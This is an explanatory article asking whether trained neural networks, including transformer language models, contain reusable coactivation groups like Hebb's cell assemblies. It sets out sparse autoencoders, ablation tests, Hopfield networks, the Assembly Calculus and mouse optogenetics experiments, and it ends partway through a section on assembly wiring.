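# Do trained neural networks contain reusable groups of units that activate together and complete themselves from partial cues?

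## What would count as a reusable coactivation structure?

Artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, compute with many simple elements whose activity varies with the input. A coactivation group is a set of elements that are active together more often than chance predicts. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, mostly describes a network one element at a time. It is an open question whether some elements form groups that function as wholes.

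Neuroscience has a stronger notion called the cell assembly, a group of neurons that learning has linked so that activating some of them tends to activate the rest. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that brains store concepts as cell assemblies.

Whether a language model contains anything similar depends on which properties of an assembly are in question and what counts as an element.

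### Units, layers and the residual stream

A unit is any element with measurable activity. The most familiar is the artificial neuron, which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the weights in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one).

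Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token of the text, and this running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of ordinary neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

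$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the bare token, and every other term is what one part of one layer adds. So whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons turned out to be poor units of analysis. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), early researchers studied neurons one by one, following neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", but found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. These polysemantic neurons occur in both brains and artificial networks. Many researchers now look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activation space (the space of all vectors that a layer can produce) that they take to represent one property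 of the input. A direction usually involves many neurons. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation vector onto its direction.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and the small overlaps between these do little harm as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give every feature its own neuron.

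If features do overlap in this way, an analyst needs a tool to pull them apart, and the standard one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the two steps as

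$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets weak responses to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its own direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results. Training penalises both the squared difference between $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ and activity in the encoder's output. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries and aimed for 80 or 160 active entries per token, so at least about 99 per cent of the entries are inactive for any given token. Researchers began applying the method to language models only a few years ago; *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in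 Language Models* (2023) applied it to Pythia-70M, which is very small by present standards.

Each dictionary entry is a latent, a candidate for a feature of the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, call the entries themselves features, but Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings. Latents also differ from features in practice, since a dictionary of 16 million latents evidently missed a good deal of what GPT-4 uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from this dictionary, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model with a tenth of its training compute.

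### Circuits, ablation and steering

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the model's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. The members of a circuit are ordered, with one feeding the next, whereas a coactivation group is an unordered list of members with a coactivation statistic.

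To find out what a component does, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes its contribution, typically by putting zero, an average value or a value from some other input in its place. If $M$ is a score for the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of the right answer, then the effect of a set of components $S$ is

$$s(S) = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced})$$

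Steering instead means setting or amplifying internal activity during a run and checking whether the output changes. The simplest method is to add a multiple of some direction $v$ to the stream, giving $h + \alpha v$. A change in the output is evidence of causal influence, but weaker evidence about mechanism, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, one intervention can affect several features together or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

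### Five claims about one group

A language model might have one latent for Beijing, one for the Chinese language and one for the yuan. The claim that these three form a "China group" could mean any of five things.

1. **Coactivation:** the three latents are active together more often than chance predicts.
2. **Joint effect:** the three together have a causal effect on the output.
3. **Reuse:** the same three latents do this work in different contexts, such as travel, trade and history.
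4. **Recruitment:** activating the Beijing latent activates the other two, with the text held fixed.
5. **Mutual support:** after the cue has gone, the members keep one another active.

One can measure coactivation just by counting the passages, or other windows of text, in which two latents are both active and comparing that count with the number expected if they were independent. But a shared topic can raise the count well above chance even when the latents have no connection to each other. Suppose a collection holds a million passages, of which 20,000 are about China. In those 20,000, the Beijing latent is active 40 per cent of the time and the yuan latent 20 per cent, independently of each other, and neither is active anywhere else. The Beijing latent is then active in 8,000 passages, the yuan latent in 4,000, and both in 1,600. Independence over the whole collection would give 8,000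 × 4,000 / 1,000,000 = 32, so the two are active together fifty times as often as chance predicts. All of the excess comes from the topic, and it disappears if one counts only within the China passages, where independence also gives 1,600.

Coactivation alone does not show that units interact. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents by how often they fire in the same documents. Dividing them into two groups separated latents active on code and mathematics from those active on English prose. Shared subject matter would produce this split whether or not the latents interact. The SAE can also create groups of its own. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence from association through intervention to counterfactuals, and argues that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next.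 For example, a correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with something else causing both.

Showing a joint effect therefore requires an intervention. The yuan latent could be active in every passage about China even if nothing in the later layers depended on it. In their work on refusals, He and colleagues first picked out latents that were active often and strongly while a model declined harmful requests, then steered with them to see whether the model refused more.

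Testing a group also requires comparing the effect of ablating the whole group with the effects of ablating each member alone. Suppose that the imagined model, after a sentence about paying a taxi driver in Beijing, gives "yuan" a probability of 60 per cent. Ablating any one of the three latents lowers that probability by 2 percentage points, and ablating all three lowers it by 40. The separate effects add up to 6 points, so the other 34 appear only when all three are ablated together. The comparison should include random sets of latents of the same size, which Barez and colleagues recommend as a control for ablations generally. They also recommend the converse test of replacing everything outside the set and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. A circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because models have redundant pathways.

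An effect on sentences about taxi fares is little evidence of an effect on sentences about trade statistics, because the model might handle those with other latents. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) makes a related criticism of circuits built from SAE latents, which capture how one feature influences another on a specific input but do not show how the features depend on each other across all inputs. To test reuse, one chooses the group's members using one kind of text, then ablates the same members on other kinds. A useful summary is the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds some threshold. The test also needs prompts on which the group should have no effect. If ablating the China group damages answers about Brazil just as badly, its members may be useful everywhere rather than specific to China.

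Recruitment requires the members of a group to activate one another, and a group can have all the properties described so far without it. Suppose the word "China" activates an earlier feature, which then activates the Beijing, language and yuan latents along three separate routes. The three latents would be active together and affect the output together in any context where the word occurs, but activating one of them would not change the others.

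The test is therefore to take a text that activates none of the three latents ("The parcel arrived on Tuesday"), push the residual stream along the Beijing direction, and check whether the other two latents activate in later layers. The check has to be in later layers because feature directions overlap, so a push along one can raise the reading of another before the network computes anything further. An equally strong push along an unrelated direction should not activate the two latents, and the Beijing push should not activate the latent for the Brazilian real. Putting the word "Beijing" in the prompt is not a substitute, because the network may have learned to activate the yuan latent from the word without using the Beijing latent.

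Even if activating some members of a group recruits the rest, the influence could run only one way and stop when the stimulation stops. Mutual support requires that activity outlast its cue, and that it do so because of the other members. Both conditions are hard to establish in a transformer. A single pass has no loops, so a latent in layer 12 cannot affect one in layer 10 within that pass. Support would have to run from the group in one layer to its counterparts in the next, or through generated text that the model then reads. Activity can also persist without mutual support, because the residual stream carries forward whatever an early layer has added and attention can return to a cue earlier in the text. An experimenter therefore has to cut off the cue, check that the group stays active, and then ablate one member to see whether the others fade or whether each was persisting on its own.

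### Why single features may be the wrong description

SAEs produce a list of latents, which researchers label one at a time. Sharkey and colleagues observe that this is reasonable only if a model's activations are like a "bag of features" with no internal structure, and that the arrangement of features seems to reflect their meaning and function. If the model computes with groups of features, the list would misdescribe it even if every label were correct.

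The mistake would have practical consequences. In the taxi example, an auditor who ablated latents one at a time would see a 2-point loss each time and conclude that the model hardly relies on any of them. Someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model might suppress one latent, but its partners could switch it back on further downstream if the group has recruitment. And a researcher might credit a steering result to a single latent when the whole group produced it.

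The opposite mistake is just as possible. Suppose the three latents share only a topic, but an analyst merges them into one "China" unit based on the counts. The analyst would then wrongly expect removing the Beijing latent to disturb the model's answers about Chinese money.

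## How does a cell assembly complete itself from a partial cue?

Hebb's account of completion starts from his proposal that when one neuron repeatedly takes part in firing another, some growth or metabolic change makes the first more effective at firing the second (Hebb, 1949). A neuron can take part in firing another only if it fires just before it, so the rule strengthens connections from neurons that fire earlier to neurons that fire just after them. The usual summary, that neurons that fire together wire together, omits this timing condition.

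Suppose the same few thousand neurons, scattered over the cortex, fire each time someone sees a dog. Hebb's rule strengthens the connections among them, and since some of these connections lead back to neurons that fired earlier, activity can circulate through the group and re-excite it. Hebb took the idea of such a loop from earlier work by Lorente de Nó. The circulating activity, called reverberation, continues after the dog is out of sight. Huyck and Passmore write in *A Review of Cell Assemblies* that it lasts on the order of seconds, while the strengthened connections last for years. One assembly can also activate another. Hebb called a chain of these activations a phase sequence, and proposed it to explain how a train of thought can continue without new sensory input.

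A cell assembly can complete itself because the connections between its neurons have been strengthened, and a neuron usually needs several inputs at about the same time to fire. In the standard model that Huyck and Passmore describe, hearing the word "dog" fires some members of the dog assembly. The remaining members receive input from many active neurons at once, so some of them fire too. This adds to the input of the rest, and activity cascades through the group. A cue that activates too few members doesn't start the cascade. Later theorists called the cascade ignition, a term that goes back to Braitenberg in 1978.

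Buzsáki (2010) points out in *Neural syntax*, however, that nothing in Hebb's scheme prevents activity from spreading to the whole network and reverberating forever. Activity can spread between assemblies because a neuron can belong to many of them, so every assembly that becomes active is also a partial cue for others. Hebb gave no rule for inhibitory connections, through which a neuron makes others less likely to fire. Later models added inhibition, either as a suppressing signal that grows with total activity or as a fixed limit on how many neurons can fire at once.

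### The Hopfield network

Hebb described all this in words. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave a model simple enough to prove things about. It has $N$ units, and each is either active (+1) or inactive (−1) and has a connection to every other. (Hopfield mostly wrote the states as 1 and 0; the ±1 form makes the algebra shorter.) A pattern $\xi^\mu$ is a list of $N$ such states. To store $p$ patterns, one sets the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to

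$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \xi_i^\mu\, \xi_j^\mu, \qquad W_{ii}=0$$

Each pattern adds $1/N$ to the weight between two units if they have the same state in that pattern and subtracts $1/N$ if their states differ. The rule is Hebbian because each weight depends only on the joint activity of the two units it connects. But it drops Hebb's condition that one cell fires before the other, so the weight from $i$ to $j$ always equals the weight from $j$ to $i$.

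To recall a pattern, one puts the network in some starting state $x$ and then updates the units one at a time in random order. The chosen unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the sum:

$$h_i = \sum_{j\neq i} W_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } h_i>0\\ -1 & \text{if } h_i<0\end{cases}$$

If the sum is exactly zero, the unit keeps its state. The cue is the network's starting state. The network receives no outside input after that, so anything it adds to the cue comes from its weights.

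### Eight units and two memories

For example, eight units can store two patterns, A and B, with the weights $(AA^{\mathsf T}+BB^{\mathsf T})/8$ and no self-connections. The weight between two units is +0.25 if they have the same state in both patterns, −0.25 if they have opposite states in both, and 0 otherwise. The cue sets the first four units to their states in A and leaves the other four at zero, meaning unknown.

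| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Cue | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summed input | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| New state | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

Unit 5, for instance, receives −0.25 from unit 2, −0.25 from unit 4 and nothing from units 1 and 3. The signs of the eight sums match pattern A, so the network recovers A in one step. Pattern B has no influence because the cue agrees with B in two places and disagrees in two, and these cancel.

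In this case the cue already held all of A's active units, and the network only had to determine which units should be off. A smaller cue is closer to what Hebb had in mind. If only units 1 and 2 are set to +, units 3 and 4 receive +0.25 and switch on, units 5 to 8 receive −0.25 and switch off, and units 1 and 2 receive zero and stay as they are. Two of A's four active units are therefore enough to complete it. But a cue has to be specific as well as large enough. Units 1 and 3 would not work, because both are + in A and in B, so the units that distinguish the two patterns (2, 4, 5 and 7) receive exactly zero.

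Once the network is in state A, each unit receives an input of 0.75 in the direction of its present state, so the units keep one another from changing. This mutual support requires loops. Completing the pattern took only one multiplication by the weights, followed by taking signs, so a feedforward layer with the same weights would give the same output. Loops become necessary for completion when the first step leaves errors that later steps have to correct.

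### Why the network settles

Hopfield showed that the updates must come to an end by assigning each state a number, its energy:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} W_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

Energy is low when units joined by positive weights have the same state and units joined by negative weights have opposite states. Suppose that unit $i$ changes by $\Delta x_i$ and all others stay fixed. Only the terms that contain $x_i$ change. Each pair appears twice in the sum, once as $W_{ij}$ and once as $W_{ji}$, and because the two are equal they combine and cancel the factor of one half:

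$$\Delta E = -\Delta x_i \sum_{j\neq i} W_{ij}\,x_j = -\Delta x_i\, h_i$$

If $h_i$ is positive, the unit's value can only stay the same or increase, and if $h_i$ is negative, it can only stay the same or decrease. So $\Delta x_i h_i$ is never negative and energy never rises. Because every change of state lowers the energy and there are finitely many states, the network must eventually stop changing. In the example with four cued units, the energy starts at −0.5 and falls to −1, −1.5, −2.25 and −3 as units 5, 6, 7 and 8 update in turn.

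A state at the bottom of such a slope is an attractor, meaning that the network returns to it after a small disturbance. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attractors that are isolated states from those that form a continuous line or ring of states, and from repeating cycles.

If either condition in the proof fails, the network can cycle forever. If two active units with a weight of −1 between them update at the same moment, each receives −1 and switches off. Each then receives +1 and switches back on, and the cycle repeats. If they update in turn, the first switches off and the second stays on, which is stable. Even with one update at a time, the network can cycle if the weights between two units differ by direction. For example, if unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, no state is stable.

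Brains do not have symmetric connections, so Hopfield also tried networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights. For a given set of weights, 50 runs from random starts all ended in one of two or three outcomes. Usually this was a stable state, but occasionally the network alternated between two states or wandered within a small region. Symmetry guarantees that a network settles, but a network can settle without it. *A computational framework for memory engrams* (Gastaldi and Gerstner, 2024) says that modern attractor theory no longer relies on symmetry. Hopfield did, however, attribute all of his interesting results to strong backward connections, which create loops. He contrasted his network with perceptrons, an earlier kind whose connections mostly ran forward.

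### How much a network can store

Stored patterns interfere with one another. When the network is in stored pattern $\nu$, the input to unit $i$ is approximately

$$h_i \approx \xi_i^\nu + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu\neq\nu}\xi_i^\mu \sum_{j\neq i}\xi_j^\mu\,\xi_j^\nu$$

The first term holds the unit in its proper state. The second comes from all the other patterns, and for random patterns it has a mean of zero and a spread of about $\sqrt{p/N}$. With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, the spread is 0.22, and the second term almost never outweighs the first. With 140 patterns, it is 0.37, and about four units in a thousand flip wrongly at the first step. Every wrong unit weakens the signal to the others. Above roughly 0.14 patterns per unit, the errors multiply until the state is far from the pattern it started in.

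In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network almost always recalled the patterns exactly when it stored five. When it stored fifteen, about half of the patterns settled into states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest settled into quite different states. Storing too many patterns damages all the memories unless the network has some way of forgetting. When Hopfield limited each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3, recent patterns survived and older ones faded.

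He also measured how recall depends on the accuracy of the cue. With 30 units and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time if the starting state differed from it in at most five units. When the starting state differed in twelve units, the rate fell to 20 per cent. From entirely random starts, about 85 per cent of runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image (every + and − exchanged), and about 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. So reaching a stable state does not show that a network has recalled something it learned.

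A network that stores too few memories can also recall one from a cue that barely resembles it. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a model of visual cortex with 2,500 neurons in its recurrent layer and room for about 160 patterns. They blended an image the network had stored with one it hadn't. When the network held only 20 patterns, it turned almost every blend into the stored image, even when the blend had little in common with that image. Near full capacity, it did this only for blends that resembled the stored image.

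### Shared members

The capacity figure assumes random patterns with half the units active. Concepts in the brain seem to occupy far fewer neurons, and related concepts share some of them. Gastaldi and Gerstner describe a weight rule for this case, in which $\xi_i^\mu$ is 1 if neuron $i$ belongs to assembly $\mu$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\gamma$ is the fraction of neurons in an assembly, and $A$ sets the overall strength:

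$$w_{ij} = A\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} (\xi_i^\mu-\gamma)(\xi_j^\mu-\gamma)$$

The model uses $\gamma = 0.0023$ for the fraction of neurons in each assembly, an estimate for the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. At this value, storing an assembly adds nearly $A$ to the weight between two of its members and subtracts about $0.002A$ from the weight between a member and an outsider. In a region of 200,000 neurons, each concept would have 460 neurons, and two unrelated concepts would share about one by chance. Recordings from patients suggest that associated concepts share 4 to 5 per cent of their neurons.

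Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, in *When shared concept cells support associations* (2021), worked out how much two assemblies can overlap before they merge. They activated one of two overlapping assemblies and tracked how closely the network's activity matched each. In the basic model, the two remained separable up to an overlap of 22 per cent. Beyond that, the second assembly became active without being stimulated, and the two in effect merged into one broader concept. The basic model also had a flaw when overlap was low, since it could keep two unrelated concepts active together.

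Inhibition that grows with total activity removed the flaw. With one setting of the inhibition and a different activation threshold, the network could recall either of two unrelated assemblies but not both at once. When two assemblies overlapped by more than 5 per cent, it could recall them separately or together, and at 50 per cent overlap it could recall them only together. These limits depend on the strength of inhibition and on how sharply a neuron responds to its input, but in general there is a middle range of overlap that allows both kinds of recall.

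Gastaldi and colleagues then made the inhibition rise and fall rhythmically and active neurons become less responsive. With these changes, the network moved from one assembly to the next through their shared neurons, much like Hebb's phase sequence. Chance overlap was not enough to produce such chains when assemblies were as sparse as those in the brain.

Completion within one assembly can look like association between two. If activating a "Beijing" unit also activates a "yuan" unit, the two might belong to one assembly, or to two assemblies that share members. We can distinguish these cases by testing whether a suitable cue can activate either unit without the other.

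### The Assembly Calculus

In a Hopfield network, the modeller chooses the patterns and calculates the weights. In *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons* (2020), Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues asked whether assemblies would form in a random network that only receives repeated stimulation, and what one could compute with them. They call the resulting system the Assembly Calculus.

The model divides the brain into areas of $n$ excitatory neurons, typically one to ten million in simulations. Within an area, and between certain pairs of areas, each neuron connects to each other neuron with a small probability $p$, typically 0.001. At each time step, only the $k$ neurons in each area with the largest total input fire, which stands in for inhibition. If neuron $i$ fires and neuron $j$ fires at the next step, any connection from $i$ to $j$ strengthens by a factor of $1+\beta$, with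 $\beta$ usually 0.1. The order of firing therefore matters, as it does in Hebb's rule but not in Hopfield's weights. A slower process rescales the weights so that they don't grow without limit.

**Projection** creates an assembly. Suppose an assembly $x$ of 1,000 neurons fires repeatedly and has connections to a second area of ten million neurons. A neuron there receives one connection from $x$ on average, but by chance the thousand with the most input have at least six. These fire first. At the next step, the second area receives input from both $x$ and these neurons, so a somewhat different thousand fires. Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate that successive sets initially overlap by about half. As the connections strengthen, the membership settles into an assembly $y$, after roughly ten steps with typical parameters. From then on, $y$ fires whenever $x$ does. Because neurons that receive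 strong input from those already firing are more likely to join, the members of $y$ end up more densely interconnected than they would be by chance, as Hebb had supposed.

Completion then needs no further mechanism. In one simulation, a random 40 per cent of an assembly's neurons were made to fire. Nearly all of the original assembly followed if its parent $x$ had fired often enough while the assembly was forming, but less of it followed when there had been less training.

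**Association** links two assemblies in the same area. When their parents fire together, some neurons of each assembly join the other, and the overlap grows with the number of joint firings. Projecting the assemblies to another area largely preserves their overlap, so the link can carry over.

**Merge** combines assemblies $x$ and $y$ from two different areas into a new assembly $z$ in a third. Strong connections run in both directions between $z$ and each of $x$ and $y$, so a later process could get from the whole to its parts. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the brain builds phrases this way, joining the assemblies for "ship" and "sunk" into one for the phrase. Merge is the most demanding of the operations because it involves five areas and needs stronger plasticity than the others.

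Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with these operations can in principle carry out arbitrary computations within a limited memory. The proof also uses commands that read which assembly has just fired, make a chosen assembly fire, and switch whole areas on and off. They concede that these commands lack the biological justification of the other operations and are there to make the system programmable. The simulations of projection and completion do not depend on the claim about arbitrary computation.

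### Assemblies defined by their readers

In all the models so far, an assembly consists of neurons that excite one another. Buzsáki argues that such connections are neither enough to define an assembly nor necessary for one. He defines an assembly by its effect on a "reader", which in the simplest case is a single downstream neuron. Neurons form an assembly for that reader if they fire close enough together for it to add up their signals, and if their combined signal makes it fire. The main type of neuron in the waking cortex can add up signals that arrive within about 10 to 30 milliseconds of one another.

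Suppose one reader has its strongest connections from neurons 1, 5 and 9, and another from neurons 2, 6 and 10. Each set is an assembly for its own reader, even if its members aren't connected to each other. If they are connected, firing together can strengthen those connections and make the group more likely to fire together again. Two different sets that make the same reader fire count as the same assembly for that reader, although another reader might respond to only one of them.

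Buzsáki's definition therefore requires coactivation and a joint effect but not recruitment or mutual support. Huyck and Passmore are stricter. They require a cell assembly to have persistent activity and prefer "neuronal ensemble" for the wider class that includes groups without it. If the Beijing, language and yuan latents in a language model had to be active together to make some later component respond, but activating one never activated the others, they would fit Buzsáki's definition but would not be an assembly in Hebb's sense.

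## Do brains contain assemblies of the kind the theory describes?

Groups of neurons in the cortex and hippocampus fire together repeatedly, and researchers have reactivated such groups in mice by stimulating only one or two members. There is less evidence that the members strongly excite one another. Two studies from 2025 looked for that wiring with electron microscopes, and neither found much of it.

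### Recalling a group by stimulating a few members

Researchers can test completion in mice by adding two genes to neurons. One produces a protein that makes the neuron fire when a laser hits it (a method called optogenetics). The other produces a protein that glows when the neuron is active, so a microscope can record how the surrounding neurons respond.

Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, used both in the visual cortex of six awake mice. At first, stimulating a single neuron had little effect on the others. The researchers then repeatedly stimulated a set of neurons together. Afterwards, stimulating certain single members recalled a group of cells that had not previously been active together, and it did so 64.5 per cent of the time. Stimulating single neurons could still recall the group the next day, and the group also became active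 spontaneously. However, only about 8 per cent of the group's members could activate it.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues think this confirms Hebb's rule. The stimulated neurons became more correlated with one another, the increase depended on the number of trials, and the other neurons did not change. But the experiment didn't measure synapses. The stimulated neurons also became more active overall, so part of the effect may come from the cells becoming easier to excite. And the group was artificial, since only about a fifth of its neurons were among those that respond to images. In Discover's *Scientists 'Reprogram' Mouse Cortical Neurons With Light*, Carrillo-Reid and Yuste cautioned that they may not have imprinted an actual memory.

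In a later experiment on groups of neurons that respond to learned stimuli, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019, *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*) trained mice to lick for water when they saw drifting stripes of one orientation (Go) and to hold back when the stripes were perpendicular (No-Go). After training, the Go stripes reliably activated an ensemble of about 14 of the recorded neurons. The researchers lowered the contrast until the mice made more mistakes, then stimulated at least two ensemble neurons identified with a statistical model as especially influential.

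They measured recall by comparing lists of active neurons on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical activity. At low contrast, the stripes alone produced activity that scored 0.26 for similarity to the Go ensemble. Stimulating the chosen neurons raised the score to 0.46, and the mice performed better. With no stripes, stimulating two neurons could make a mouse lick, as long as the rest of the ensemble became active. The test without stripes is the better test of recruitment, because at low contrast the stripes supply some of the input.

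Carrillo-Reid and colleagues also tried to disrupt the ensemble. While the mice watched the Go stripes, they stimulated 6 to 13 neurons from outside it. The number of active Go neurons fell from about six to about one, and performance fell from 81.5 to 66.8 per cent. The ensemble therefore seems to matter for the behaviour, but the stimulation also added irrelevant activity, which might have confused the mice by itself.

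Recall from two neurons is unusual. According to *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, a 2022 review, other experiments activated 10 to 30 neurons at once. When the light directly activates more of a group, fewer neurons are left for the group to activate by completing itself.

There is also evidence of completion in ordinary vision. An illusory contour is an edge that viewers see between shapes where the image has no line. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) reports experiments on four mice in which researchers identified the neurons that respond to illusory contours and those that respond to the real segments around them, then stimulated each kind with light. Stimulating the illusory-contour neurons drove pattern completion within the visual cortex, although earlier work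 had shown that these neurons' response to such images depends on feedback from higher areas.

Stimulating part of a group does not always activate the rest. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025), researchers stimulated sets of visual neurons that prefer the same orientation, with no image present. Other neurons with that preference became either more active or less active, depending on how many neurons the researchers stimulated. So the size of the cue matters in the cortex as it does in the models, but a larger cue may also cause more inhibition.

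### Reactivating a memory

An engram is the physical trace of a memory. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) credits the term to Richard Semon. To find the neurons involved, researchers use a gene called Fos, which switches on briefly after a neuron has been strongly active. They arrange for Fos to trigger production of a light-sensitive protein, but only during a chosen period. Neurons that were active while the animal learned something then respond to light days or weeks later.

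*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes a test of this kind with a good control. Mice received foot shocks in one chamber when they were 17 days old and had forgotten the experience by adulthood. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers put them in a different chamber and switched a light on and off over the tagged hippocampal neurons. The mice froze, a sign of fear, significantly more when the light was on. Mice that had visited the first chamber without receiving shocks had just as many tagged neurons, but the light did not make them freeze.

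The effect also occurs with other kinds of forgetting and with memories that don't involve fear. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) report in *silent memory engrams* that light can produce full recall in animals with amnesia from a drug that blocks protein synthesis. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice saw two objects but a day later no longer remembered where the objects had been. When light stimulated the tagged pathway, the mice spent more time exploring the object that had moved. Stimulating tagged neurons can also substitute for showing an image. In *Causal role for sleep-dependent reactivation of learning-activated sensory ensembles*, researchers tagged visual neurons that responded to stripes of one orientation, then paired light on those neurons with shocks. Twelve hours later, the mice froze more at the sight of those stripes than at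 stripes of another orientation.

These experiments show that the tagged neurons have a joint effect on behaviour. They are weaker evidence of completion, because the light reaches tagged neurons in bulk instead of activating a small part of the group. Evidence of completion has to come from how the rest of the brain responds. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (Roy et al., 2022) reports that stimulating tagged neurons in CA1, the output area of the hippocampus, activated some of the brain regions that are active in natural recall, and that activity levels across regions correlated significantly with those in natural recall. This looks like completion at the scale of regions, but a region can be active again without the same neurons firing in it.

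Recordings of individual neurons give the theory less support. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, recorded CA1 while they stimulated its tagged neurons. Both tagged and untagged neurons changed their firing, but neurons that usually fired together still did so, and neurons that fire at particular places still fired at the same places. The network preserved its own patterns instead of reproducing the one that the light imposed. A mouse that freezes under the light may therefore not have revived the activity it had when it learned the fear.

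### Neurons that respond to a whole assembly

Buzsáki defines an assembly as a set of neurons that together make a downstream "reader" fire. Boucly, Pompili and colleagues, in *Flexible communication between cell assemblies and ‘reader’ neurons*, looked for such readers in four rats by recording from the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, which are connected in both directions. They used sleep recordings so that no outside stimulus would drive both areas. They found 347 pairs in which an amygdala neuron fired 10 to 30 milliseconds after a prefrontal assembly more often than expected by chance, and 502 pairs in which a prefrontal neuron followed an amygdala assembly in the same way.

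To test whether readers were responding only to one or two influential members, Boucly and colleagues discarded every event in which the most effective members had fired. The readers still responded well above their baseline. They also statistically modeled each reader's response to individual members, using spikes from outside the assembly events. If the reader responded to each input independently, this model should also predict its response to the assembly, but the actual response was larger. The response also depended on which members fired. One spike from each of two members had a different effect from two spikes from one of them.

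The readers' response rose along an S-shaped curve as more members became active, so a large enough part of the assembly had much the same effect as the whole. Boucly and colleagues call this pattern completion, but it is completion in a weaker sense than Hebb's, because the missing members don't have to become active.

After fear conditioning, prefrontal neurons responded more strongly to amygdala assemblies than after a control session, which suggests that learning can change which neurons respond to an assembly. But all of this evidence comes from recordings, so a third area could have driven both the assembly and the neurons that seemed to respond to it. Ruling this out would require silencing neurons only when they join an assembly, which Boucly and colleagues say current techniques cannot do.

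Researchers can intervene in a simpler case, groups of visual neurons that share a preferred orientation. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026), they used light to activate such groups without showing the mouse anything. A decoder trained only on responses to real images could classify the resulting activity. The group thus sends a specific signal to other areas, but the experiment doesn't show whether activating the neurons together does more than activating them separately.

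### Are the members wired together?

Hebb's rule predicts that neurons in an assembly have stronger connections to one another than to neurons outside it. Wagner-Carena, Kate and colleagues tested this in mouse visual cortex in a 2025 preprint, *Hebb's Vision*. They recorded activity while mice watched natural films, then reconstructed the same piece of tissue with an electron microscope and matched the recorded neurons to the reconstructed ones. They identified assemblies from the recordings alone. Many assemblies had neurons in common, and some neurons belonged to no assembly.

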